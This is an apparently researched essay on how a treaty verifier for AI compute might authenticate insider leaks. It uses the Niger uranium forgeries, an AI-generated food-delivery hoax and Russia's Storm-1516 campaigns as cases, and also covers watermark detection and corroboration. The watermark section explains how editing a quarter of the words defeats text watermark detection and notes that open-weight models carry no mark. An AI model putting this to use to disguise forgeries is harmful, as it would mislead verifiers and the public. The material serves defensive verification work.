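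A job scheduler assigns work to chips and records who ran what, on which machines and for how long. Its logs are usually plain text, which anyone can write, but the figures have to be consistent with each other. A six-day run on 2,000 chips would appear as 288,000 chip-hours. If the 250 servers holding those chips drew up to about 2.5 megawatts, the run would also have used up to about 360 megawatt-hours of electricity. Agreement between these figures helps authenticate the logs only when one of them comes from a separate source, such as the electricity meter.

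The ranking changes if the forger is an insider. An administrator can rewrite a scheduler log or a repository in an afternoon, but can't change a foreign supplier's records or a hash the verifier has already received.

### Authentic documents that mislead

Genuine documents can be old but presented as new. The Macron leak included a folder named "Macron_201705", as if it held material from May 2017. Jeangène Vilmer found that it contained papers from 2002 about a SIM card maker and a Lebanese-French businessman. Macron was a student then and had no connection to either, but the folder started a rumour that he was working with the Islamic State. The engineer's inventory could similarly be a real list of chips that left the building a year ago.

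People can also read too much into a real email. In 2020 a security expert checked the DKIM signature on one message from the Biden laptop and found it authentic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cybersecurity expert says Hunter Biden email about former VP meeting Burisma official*. In the email, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma thanked Hunter Biden for an opportunity to meet his father. The signature is good evidence that the adviser's account sent the message, but it can't establish whether the adviser and Joe Biden met, for how long, or what they talked about.

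Other documents describe plans that were never carried out. Data-centre managers draw up budgets, ask for quotes and plan expansions that their companies later cancel, and a plan for 2,000 chips can look much like a list of 2,000 installed chips. But a plan usually gives quantities and target dates, while an inventory of installed hardware should give a serial number and rack position for each item. If the engineer's list has neither serial numbers nor rack positions, the verifier should ask whether anyone ever bought the chips.

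## Check a document's claims against public facts: the Niger uranium forgeries

If a document has no digital signature and no surviving original, a verifier can still check its names, dates and laws against public records. This is largely how the IAEA exposed a set of forged papers in early 2003. The papers appeared to show Niger, a West African uranium producer, agreeing to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium powder that can be processed into reactor fuel or material for bombs. American officials had held copies for almost four months before the IAEA received them.

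### From Rome to Vienna

The CIA heard about the alleged deal before it saw any documents. Between October 2001 and March 2002, it issued three reports based on information from a foreign intelligence service, which press accounts have identified as Italy's. One report supposedly gave the text of the agreement word for word.

On 9 October 2002 a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama took copies of the papers to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them, according to a CIA chronology attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The embassy showed the papers to CIA officers, who kept no copy because the embassy was already sending the papers to the State Department. A week later, State Department analysts offered copies to other agencies. Someone from the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault. The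 CIA's Iraq analysts thought they already had the exact wording, so they did not ask for the papers and received them only on 16 January 2003.

Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003) reports that the IAEA had been asking for evidence since September 2002, when Britain published a dossier about Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, asked again on 6 January 2003, after a State Department fact sheet had named Niger. Scoop's *CIA Warned White House Last Oct* recounts that an American official told CNN the IAEA got the papers within days of their arrival in September. The CIA's chronology gives different dates for both the arrival and the handover to the IAEA, and it is more believable because it is detailed and does not make the CIA look good.

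The handover on 4 February resulted partly from a misunderstanding. The State Department's intelligence bureau had urged officials to give the IAEA the documents themselves. In its covering note, the CIA said only that officials could pass on "the information", and somebody took this as permission to hand over the documents.

### How Baute's team tested the papers

Baute's team received about half a dozen letters and other messages, many with Niger government letterheads. A senior IAEA official told Prospect that anyone using Google could have spotted some of the mistakes. To find others, the team needed genuine papers for comparison. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, it obtained correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared the format, contents and signatures. It also questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal. Iraq suggested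 that an official's tour of African countries in February 1999 might have started the story. Outside experts agreed with the IAEA's conclusion that the documents were not authentic.

The denials were weak evidence, since both governments would also have denied a real sale. Niger could even have supplied misleading samples of its letters, but it could not change the public record of who was foreign minister in 2000.

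The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, did not list the errors when he announced the result. Prospect, Scoop and later official inquiries reported the errors listed below.

| Error | What an examiner needed to find it |
|---|---|
| A letter dated 10 October 2000 bore the signature of Allele Habibou, who had left office as foreign minister in 1989 | A list of Niger's foreign ministers |
| The letterhead on that letter belonged to a military government of the 1980s | A genuine letter from 2000 |
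| The president's signature looked "childlike" | A genuine signature |
| The agreement cited an out-of-date legal provision | Niger's laws as they stood in 2000 |
| The date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000" fell on a Friday | A calendar |
| Words were misspelled, and officials and institutions had the wrong titles | The original text and a reader who knew Niger's government |
| The official stamps had irregularities | Genuine stamps |
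| A companion paper described Iraq and Iran joining a military campaign against world powers, run from Niger's embassy in Rome | General knowledge, since the two countries were enemies |

Some of these errors are much stronger evidence of forgery than others. A clerk can get a weekday wrong or use old letterhead by mistake, but can't obtain the signature of a minister who left office eleven years earlier.

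The deal was also implausible. Cirincione (2004) points out in *Niger Uranium* that 500 tons was about a sixth of Niger's yearly output. A French-led consortium controlled both of the country's mines and sold the uranium before it was mined, so a diversion on that scale would have been hard to hide.

### Hours or weeks?

Prospect reports that Baute's team established within a few hours that the papers were fake. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLIVE in 2023 that the check took hours and a few Google searches, after weeks of waiting for the papers. But the IAEA did not give the United States its analysis until 3 March, 27 days after receiving the papers, and ElBaradei announced the finding to the Security Council on 7 March.

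These accounts are compatible because the first doubts came before the formal finding. A search could show within hours that a signature was wrong. It presumably took much of the month to get answers from two governments, compare the documents with genuine letters and consult outsiders. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, writes that the IAEA should announce conclusions "when, and only when, they become indisputable".

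### What the summaries left out

Most American analysts had been working from the CIA's three reports, which did not contain the most obvious mistakes. The reports named seven people. The two senior officials had held the posts described. Two of the five junior officials had not, but few analysts would have recognised their names. Even a State Department analyst who had recently been deputy head of the US embassy in Niger noticed nothing wrong. The reports did include the date wrongly given as a Wednesday, but apparently nobody checked it against a calendar.

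When the CIA finally had the papers, it sent them to the State Department for translation and got the English version on 7 February. According to the CIA's chronology, the translation lost the errors in format and grammar, which were "key forensic clues".

A verifier therefore needs the engineer's files in their original language and layout. A government that offers only a summary or a translation may have removed, even unintentionally, the mistakes that would expose a forgery. The verifier also needs to examine the originals closely. Two CIA analysts looked at the Niger papers before the translation and noticed some inconsistencies, but one said the forgery was not "jumping out at us". The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*, from its 2004 report, blame analysts at the CIA and the DIA for not examining the papers carefully enough to see obvious problems.

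### What the United States told the IAEA

Four days after ElBaradei's announcement, the CIA wrote that it did not dispute the finding. Its memo, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), adds that when the United States handed over the documents, it had "expressed concern about their veracity." The memo quotes the warning to the IAEA: "We could not confirm these reports and have questions regarding some specific claims." The warning went on to say that Iraq might nonetheless be seeking a secret source of uranium.

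This was a caveat, but much milder than some officials' doubts. On 13 January a State Department analyst had emailed colleagues at other agencies that the purchase agreement was "probably a hoax". Baute could not have learned from "questions regarding some specific claims" that one American agency suspected a forgery. The memo also says that a foreign government provided the documents, whereas the chronology sent to the Office of the Vice President three weeks later traces them to the journalist in Rome.

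An AI agreement should require a government that forwards a document to disclose in writing where it got the document and whether any of its own agencies think it is fake. Otherwise the verifier has to rediscover doubts the sender already had.

### Why earlier doubts did not stop the claim

Several officials had questioned the story long before the IAEA did. Cirincione writes that the US ambassador to Niger, a Marine general and former ambassador Joseph Wilson, whom the CIA sent to Niger in February 2002, all thought a sale very unlikely. State Department analysts also doubted that Niger would or could sell the uranium. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* describes how one of them saw the papers in October 2002, noticed a "funky" stamp and thought the companion paper "completely implausible". He suspected all the papers because the stamps on the two sets matched.

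The CIA also had doubts. That same month its director, George Tenet, had the claim removed from a speech President Bush was to give in Cincinnati. Yet on 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy significant quantities of uranium from Africa.

Part of the explanation is a clerical error. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, editors accidentally put the State Department's dissent, which called the claim "highly dubious", in a section on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The CIA also considered the uranium a minor part of its case and did not make getting the papers a priority. In January, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme other than the tubes, CIA analysts included the African reports. One analyst later admitted lowering his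 standard for what to include because there was so little else.

When the CIA and White House officials discussed the line for Bush's speech, they worried about exposing a secret source, and citing the British avoided that. Both said they never discussed whether the claim was credible. Tenet did not read the draft. In July he accepted responsibility and said the 16 words "should never have been included" (Tenet (2003), in *Statement From CIA Director George Tenet On Niger*).

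### Did other evidence survive the forgery?

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) acknowledges that a forged contract doesn't prove that Iraq never looked for uranium. The British government said that its own claim rested on separate intelligence.

In July 2004 the Butler review, a British inquiry into prewar intelligence, called the dossier's statements on African uranium "well-founded", and by extension Bush's sentence too, in a passage reproduced by Power Line. It relied on intelligence about the Democratic Republic of Congo and about a visit to Niger by Iraqi officials in 1999. Uranium made up about three-quarters of Niger's exports and Iraq had bought it there before, so the British thought the officials had probably discussed it. The review added that Britain did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment, and that the forgery therefore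 did not undermine the assessment.

Some evidence from Niger supports this. A former prime minister told Wilson that in June 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations". The former prime minister took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

But a government can rely on a forgery without holding a copy. The CIA did so through its three reports, which it recalled in April 2003. A French official told the State Department in November 2002 that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The following March, Baute told the Americans that the French had based this belief on the same forged papers and now seemed "embarrassed". Talking Points Memo argues that many of the supposedly separate reports came from these papers, which would make them another case of circular reporting. Britain's sources may have been independent,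 but a motion quoted in Lynne Jones' *The Butler Review* says the government gave the IAEA no intelligence on the subject, so the inspectors could not test it.

Critics also objected that Iraq already had some 550 tons of yellowcake (The Independent's *Butler 'wrong' on Iraq uranium link*). This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the stock was under IAEA seal and a secret weapons programme would have needed uranium that inspectors didn't know about. The search after the invasion provides better evidence. According to *The search for WMD*, part of the British Chilcot inquiry's report, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991, and only one offer, which Iraq turned down. In June 2003 the CIA concluded internally that it no longer had enough evidence that Iraq had tried to get uranium from abroad.

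The Butler review makes a reasonable case that Iraqis might have asked about uranium in 1999. That is not evidence of a deal, and the review found the evidence of a purchase inconclusive.

### Who made the papers?

Nobody has publicly established who forged the documents. An IAEA official told Prospect that somebody had cut and pasted old letterheads and signatures. Press reports suggested Iraqi exiles, the Italians and the French as possible forgers. Prospect raised the possibility of a British propaganda operation, but none of its sources could confirm one. The Senate committee did not examine the question because the FBI was investigating.

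Reporters later identified the journalist's source as Rocco Martino, an Italian who had worked with his country's military intelligence service. Martino said he got the papers through a contact at Niger's embassy in Rome and had believed they were real. The Italian government denied that its intelligence service had made them. In 2005 the FBI concluded that the forgery was more likely a scheme to make money than an attempt to influence American policy.

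If the FBI was right, the papers were the work of a fabricator, not a planted report. The crude mistakes fit that explanation, but they don't rule out a state, which might use a careless forger or one it could disown. The papers were also good enough to mislead several governments. A verifier can reject a document without knowing who forged it, but it should not accuse a rival state on this kind of evidence.

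### Thirteen days before the war

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, 13 days after ElBaradei's announcement. Charbonneau writes that ElBaradei's team had hoped the news might make Washington and London reconsider. If the IAEA had received the papers when the embassy did and had taken the same 31 days, it would have announced the result around 9 November 2002, eleven weeks before Bush's speech. Bush would then have had much more difficulty using the uranium claim, but the war might still have happened, because the claim was a small part of the American case and Powell left it out of his UN speech.

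The correction was also slow. The White House conceded in July 2003 that the documents were forged (PBS's *Officials Back Away From Prewar Iraq Nuclear Claims* (2003)). A year later, the Senate committee noted that the intelligence agencies had still not published a correction of their claim that Iraq was seeking uranium.

A verifier can't spend a month on the engineer's inventory list if the alleged chips could finish a banned training run in six days. On the first day, it should do quick checks, such as whether the manager named on the list held that job on the list's date, whether the manufacturer had started shipping that model of chip by then, and whether the company was using that legal name. If any check fails, the verifier should tell the parties at once that the document is in doubt, but call it forged only when it is sure. Baute's rule allows this, since he also says the IAEA should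 report uncertainties for as long as they exist. The agreement could also require any government that cites a document in public to give the verifier its copy the same day.

A serious mismatch with public facts is strong evidence against a document, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the document is genuine, because a careful forger can look up the same public records.

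## Handle evidence that generative AI could have made

The Niger papers included a letter signed by a minister who had left office eleven years earlier. Forgers today can avoid many such mistakes because generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request) can write a long technical document in a convincing style within minutes. The fake "Uber" paper made this way fooled a technology reporter in January 2026.

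### The food-delivery whistleblower

Someone with a new Reddit account claimed to be a software engineer about to quit a large food-delivery company. The writer alleged that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld well-paid orders from those who most needed work. The post got about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, contacted the account and got a reply nine minutes later. The source sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred out. The next morning, the source sent an 18-page paper dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page.

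Newton explains in Platformer why the paper persuaded him at first. Its charts and formulas looked like those in real AI papers, and he didn't know enough to see that they were nonsense. Delivery companies had also done comparable things before, and he badly wanted the story. The paper was about a scoring system, but it backed up every allegation in the post and even covered how to evade regulators. That should have counted against it, because documents that employees write for their own purposes rarely support an accusation point by point.

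The hoax then came apart in four steps:

1. Newton asked for current or former colleagues who could explain the paper. "Not really," the source answered, having already asked when he would publish and mentioned that other reporters had the document.
2. He uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect the invisible watermark that Google puts in its AI images. The result was "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI."
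3. He asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile. The source said goodbye and deleted the messaging account a few hours later.
4. A former ride-sharing engineer read the paper and found various mistakes. Companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, the engineer said, and don't write down sinister plans.

The Verge was separately checking the same source. The source's badge read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026).

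The refusal to name colleagues was weak evidence, since a genuine whistleblower might want to protect them. The watermark was much stronger evidence but still not conclusive, because an employee who used an AI editor to blur the name on a real badge might have got a similar result. Newton was right to ask the source about it and see how they responded. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* reports that Uber and DoorDash denied that the post was about them.

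### What a long document used to prove

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the paper credible largely because it would have taken so long to produce. Few pranksters would spend weeks on a technical document to fool one reporter.

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of genuine insiders can supply a detailed technical document but only 2% of fabricators would make one. The document is then 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 times as probable if the source is genuine. A verifier who initially gave the source a 10% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 74%. If AI makes the job so easy that 40% of fabricators do it, the ratio drops to 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, and the verifier should raise the estimate only to about 12%.

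Reading the document still takes as long as before. If a verifier received 100 fabricated packages and spent four hours on each, it would lose ten weeks of one person's working time. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that the hoax was probably a prank but that Russian influence operations also waste journalists' time with false leads. The verifier should therefore ask its short questions first and read the long attachments only after the sender has answered.

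Good prose is also weak evidence now. Readers on Reddit became suspicious because the post was in much better English than the writer's later replies. But an honest engineer writing in a second language might also use a chatbot to tidy up a report. The verifier should ask at the start whether the sender used AI, and on which files, because an innocent explanation is easier to believe if the sender gives it before anyone finds a watermark.

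### Russia's staged whistleblowers

Some false witnesses work for states. The best-documented examples come from a Russian operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, examined 77 campaigns that the operation ran between August 2023 and March 2025. It estimates that the operators recruited people for more than half of them, to record a voice-over, act in a scene or pose as a whistleblower. In 45 of the 77, the story first appeared on a throwaway social media account.

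In September 2023 a woman posing as an employee of Cartier's New York shop said on video that Ukraine's first lady had spent more than a million dollars there. Fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. A year later, in another video, an actor in a wheelchair claimed that Kamala Harris, then running for US president, had paralysed her in a hit-and-run. The video received 7 million views on X alone, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The television station supposedly behind it did not exist, and its X-rays came from medical journals (Swenson (2024), in *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm*).

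In November 2025 a man calling himself James Okafor said that Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, had injured him with a private plane at a British airport. The story drew 7.8 million views in four days. Huet, Wolf and Maitland refuted it in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (2026) by asking the airport, where a manager said that no such accident had happened and no James Okafor had ever worked there. They counted 34 false claims about France and Germany from January 2025 to February 2026, with 274 million views on X. Views don't show how many people believed a story, but Meduza reports in *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) that JD Vance, then a senator, repeated a fake story about Ukrainian officials buying yachts.

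The operators did not need AI for the Harris video. Clint Watts of Microsoft said at the time that many foreign groups had returned to older methods because AI was "probably more time-consuming and not more effective". But the same operation had been using artificial voices and faces since at least February 2024, which let its whistleblowers appear undisguised. In October 2024 it released a video of a man accusing Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault. The man it named was a real former pupil of Walz's school, and the operators had probably generated the video from photographs of him. By 2026 they were routinely processing audio and video with AI, according to Meduza, and in the first quarter they produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. Elections in Hungary and Armenia may explain some of the increase.

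In November 2026 hackers published messages from John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom the European Union has sanctioned over the campaign. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, asking Dougan in May 2022 to post two links, which he did immediately. The same officer regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running fake news websites, according to *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026). Dougan denies any link to the Russian government. The messages need the same checks as any other leak.

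The operation is still running. It spread four false stories about the Baltic states in the summer of 2026, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). All these campaigns targeted the public, and ordinary questions about names and employers exposed many of the false witnesses. But the known cases don't include any that went undetected, and a state trying to deceive a treaty verifier would have a much smaller audience and could take more care.

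### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI tool adds to what it makes. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes tests under 30 kinds of alteration, with the detectors set to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked images.

A text watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking one of several likely next words. In a common design, a secret key marks about half of the candidates as favoured at each step, and the model picks those slightly more often. A 200-word passage by a person would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A passage with 125 would very probably be the model's work, because fewer than one in 3,000 passages by a person would contain that many by chance.

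Editing weakens the evidence quickly, because which words are favoured depends on the words just before them. If the favoured words depend on the previous two, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves 0.75³, or about 42%, of the pattern intact. The 25 extra favoured words fall to about 10, an excess that ordinary writing reaches fairly often. OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), show a similar drop. When set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, its detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

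Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, the tool that creates a file attaches a digitally signed provenance record describing how it made the file. Like a DKIM signature on an email, the signature shows who signed and whether anyone has altered the file since. But the record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and format changes among the causes, which is why the company also adds SynthID to its images.

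Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the company that made the AI. Developers train them on many human-made and AI-made examples so that they can estimate which group a new file resembles. The best have become accurate. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on text and found that one, Pangram, had error rates near zero on medium and long passages. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven older detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. A verifier would need to know how accurate a current detector is on the language its insiders write in.

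| Method | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A participating company's tool made or edited the file | Output from tools that add no mark; short, mixed or heavily rewritten text |
| Signed record | Who signed the file, and what they recorded about its origin | Files that have lost the record, as a photograph of a screen does |
| Statistical detector | The file resembles known AI output | Output from unfamiliar models; paraphrased text; images that someone has re-photographed |

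The methods work best together. On 17 November 2026 an X user posted a picture of what looked like a Homeland Security memo warning agents that an iPhone update was recording their conversations for Apple. The next day Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27* (2026) reported the results of four checks. Pangram rated the picture very likely AI-made, Sightengine put the chance that it contained AI at 98%, and ZeroGPT gave it a 1% chance of being authentic. The SynthID detector found a watermark showing that somebody had "made or edited" the picture with OpenAI's tools. The first three results are statistical and may share the same blind spots, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The watermark is a different kind of evidence, and it also identified the company whose tool was involved. Lead Stories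 reached its conclusion without waiting for Apple or the department to reply.

### A missing watermark proves nothing

Many AI tools add no watermark. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developers have published its files, and run it without a watermark. Anthropic has committed to marking text from the day of release for Claude models that it launches in the European Union from 2 August 2026 (Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU, but developers who build on its models can choose whether to use the watermark. A state with its own AI laboratories can use a model that no outside detector covers. Watermark checks will therefore catch careless fabricators far more often than they catch intelligence services.

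Suppose half of forgers use a tool with OpenAI's watermark and change a quarter of the words, while the rest use unmarked tools. The detector would flag 17% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 9% overall. It would find nothing in 91% of forgeries and 99% of genuine texts. If the detector finds nothing, someone who thought a document 50% likely to be forged should lower that to 48%.

A positive result can also mislead. Claude's watermark may appear on a text that a person wrote and only asked Claude to proofread, format or translate, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Staff at an AI laboratory probably draft many of their genuine emails with AI. If 6% of genuine emails set off the detector for that reason, a forged email is only 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. A mark on the engineer's photograph of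 the racks would be much more serious, and the verifier should ask for the original file from the camera.

The verifier should not upload the engineer's files to a company's public checker, because that company may be the one accused. It needs detectors it can run on its own computers. These may be hard to get unless the agreement provides for them, since OpenAI is opening its text detector to researchers first (OpenAI, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026).

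### When the accused calls real evidence fake

The existence of convincing fakes also helps the guilty. A host state can dismiss a genuine photograph of its hidden chips as AI-made. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. The five experiments surveyed more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who made the false claim gained support, and did better than those who apologised or kept silent. The claim worked against written reports but largely failed against video. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

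Video may since have lost some of that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that falsely calling a genuine recording a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person or event) does appear to discredit it. Nobody has run such an experiment on diplomats, who have expert advisers and their own interests. But the engineer's evidence is mostly an inventory list and emails, and denial worked against written evidence in the earlier study.

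A host state could also run detectors on many genuine files and publish only a result that wrongly flags one as AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine files, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With three such detectors whose errors are independent, the chance rises to about 45%. The parties should agree beforehand which detectors count and at what settings, and the verifier should report every result.

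A bare claim that the evidence is fake gives the verifier almost no information, as with Niger's denial of the uranium sale. The host should have to name the file it disputes and give a reason that others can check, such as a serial number that the manufacturer never issued. The verifier should finish authenticating the evidence before the host learns of it, and have an explanation ready to publish if the host publicly calls it fake. The fact-checking result suggests that a prompt explanation can remove much of the advantage the host gains from that claim.

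### Evidence that AI can't easily supply

Newton's simplest questions, about colleagues and a name, helped end the hoax as much as the software did. Live questioning is therefore still useful, but an impostor on a video call could use an AI-generated face or read answers from a chatbot. Important interviews should take place in person, with no phones or earpieces in the room.

Questions about site-specific details also work against a chatbot. If inspectors visited the declared part of the data centre last spring, the verifier could ask the engineer what delayed them and which door they asked to have opened. An inspector from a rival state may have briefed a planted source, so the verifier should choose details that only one or two inspectors know.

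Physical items also keep much of their value as evidence. A discarded shipping label or a failed cable from the hidden racks has serial numbers, wear and perhaps dust that an examiner can compare with other material from the site. The item, like serial numbers on a list, still needs something to link it to the building. The verifier shouldn't encourage the engineer to remove anything that somebody would miss.

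Better AI doesn't weaken hashes that a laboratory sent to the verifier before the dispute, because fluent writing doesn't help a forger produce a file that matches one.

### AI as a checker

A verifier with few staff will want to use AI itself. AI can check every date and job title in a document against public records, which alone would have exposed the Niger papers within minutes. It can also compare a leaked inventory with thousands of pages of declarations in several languages.

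AI tools used to check evidence can also repeat false claims. In a March 2025 audit, the company NewsGuard found that four leading chatbots presented a staged Storm-1516 video as fact and cited articles about it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025). The video supposedly showed Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Newer models may do better, but any system that searches the web is vulnerable to circular reporting.

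An accused party can also influence what such a system finds. During the food-delivery hoax, DoorDash wrote a blog post partly so that chatbots would pick up its side of the story. DoorDash was answering a false accusation, but a host state hiding a cluster could do the same.

Asking a chatbot whether a file looks AI-made is also different from running a watermark detector. Newton points out that AI systems are notoriously unreliable at recognising their own output, but he trusted Gemini's answer about the badge because it was based on a specific watermark. When an AI reports a contradiction, it should give the exact passage and the conflicting record, and a person should check both.

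The best models come from companies that the agreement would regulate, so the verifier should run its checking software on its own machines and use models from more than one country. Before relying on any model, the verifier should test the software on a mix of known forgeries and genuine laboratory documents, including some that staff drafted with AI, and count how many of each the software gets wrong.

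## Corroborate the allegation with evidence the insider does not control

If 2,000 unregistered chips are running in the engineer's hall, they are using electricity and giving off heat, and somebody delivered them. Other people hold records of all this, so a verifier can look for the chips without relying on the engineer or the files. Corroboration means support from evidence that the source did not supply and could not have influenced. The verifier needs it even if every file is authentic, because a genuine inventory may be a year old or come from another site.

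### What else should be true if the chips are there

As with an inspection, the verifier should write down its predictions before it looks.

The 250 servers would draw up to 2.5 megawatts, and cooling and electrical losses might bring the total to about 3 megawatts. To train one model together, the chips also need a fast network. In a common design with 64-port switches, each lower switch connects 32 chips and has 32 links to an upper layer. For 2,000 chips, this design needs 63 lower switches, 32 upper ones and about 4,000 cables.

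| Prediction | Who holds the evidence | How soon the verifier could check | How often it would appear without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 megawatts of extra power | The verifier, if it has a meter on the hall; otherwise the operator or grid company | Same day with its own meter; weeks otherwise | Often, because lawful servers get busier or operators add more |
| Cooling for 3 megawatts of heat | The chiller supplier; satellite companies, if the units are outdoors | Days for images; weeks for sales records | Often, because operators install cooling ahead of need |
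| Delivery of 250 servers | The manufacturer, shipper and customs office | Days to weeks, if they are abroad and cooperate | Often at a growing site, but rarely with serial numbers missing from every register |
| About 95 switches and 4,000 cables | The network supplier and the installers | Weeks | Sometimes, as part of a declared expansion |
| Installers and extra staff in the hall | The employer, contractors and the staff themselves | The next routine round of interviews | Often, because halls need maintenance |

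The last column is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured these rates at AI data centres. Only the meter, and perhaps the images, would produce an answer within the six days that a banned training run could take.

Adding a date makes a prediction a much stronger test. Suppose lawful changes raise the hall's power use by 3 megawatts about five times a year. A rise at some point during the year is almost certain even if the allegation is false, so it barely supports the allegation. But if the engineer says that technicians switched on the racks in the first half of March, the chance of a lawful change causing a rise in those two weeks is only about 17%.

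A flat meter reading doesn't prove innocence either. At a site that uses 100 megawatts, the operator could hide the new servers by running the declared ones 3% less. Meters are also better at showing that hardware is on than at showing what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart think workloads would be difficult to classify by power consumption if a state were trying to disguise them.

### Why satellite images may miss the cluster

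At four servers to a rack, the cluster would fill about 63 racks. With aisles, they would take up roughly 160 square metres, less than a tennis court, in a building that might cover several football pitches.

The cluster's heat would be just as hard to pick out. A large outdoor chiller can remove one or two megawatts, so the cluster might need two or three more units on a roof that already has dozens. If the operator had first removed old servers that used the same amount of power, nothing outside would need to change. The new servers might arrive in about ten lorry-loads, which would not stand out at a site that was already expanding.

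Baker and colleagues call satellite images a "less robust" supplement to their six layers of verification. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run across many sites.

Satellite images are better at testing claims about the outside of a building. Curveball had described how trucks entered, and the images showed a wall across their path. If the engineer mentions a new chiller on the north side, the verifier can buy archived images and see when it appeared.

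### When two reports are really one

Suppose a friendly government tells the verifier that it has also heard about 2,000 hidden chips at this site. The government may have talked to another employee. But the engineer may have written to both the government and the verifier, or an ally may have read the engineer's message and passed the claim on to the government. Circular reporting of this kind made the case against Iraq look much stronger than it was.

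To find out, the verifier should:

1. Ask who first saw the chips, and when. The name of the agency that passed on the report doesn't answer this.
2. Trace each report back, person by person. If two chains lead to the same observer, they count as one source.
3. Compare the mistakes. Two witnesses may both be right about the building because the building is real, but if both misspell a contractor's name in the same way, one has probably copied the other.
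4. Check whether the later report contains anything that the earlier one did not.
5. Give a report no extra weight if the government behind it won't say enough to rule out a shared origin.

The engineer can't alter the grid company's power-use figures, but may have seen them. Someone fabricating an allegation who noticed that power use jumped in March could claim that chips arrived in March, and the figures would then seem to confirm it. A shipping record held by a foreign supplier is better corroboration, provided the engineer had no access to it.

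### From a report to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

All the inputs below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that 2% of sites like this one hide a cluster. Most insiders keep quiet, so there is a 30% chance of receiving such a report if the chips are there. If they are not, error or invention produces one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30, and the odds become

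(0.02 ÷ 0.98) × 30 ≈ 0.61

which is a probability of 0.61 ÷ 1.61, or about 38%.

Now suppose that rival states also plant reports, so that an innocent site has a 6% chance of being reported. The ratio falls to 5 and the probability to about 9%, so the verifier should believe the same message from the engineer much less.

The verifier then reads its own meter and finds an unexplained rise in the fortnight of the alleged violation. If such a rise would appear 80% of the time with a violation and 20% of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the probability of a violation rises from 9% to about 29%.

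| Share of sites with a hidden cluster | After the report, no planting | After the report, with planting | With planting, after the meter reading |
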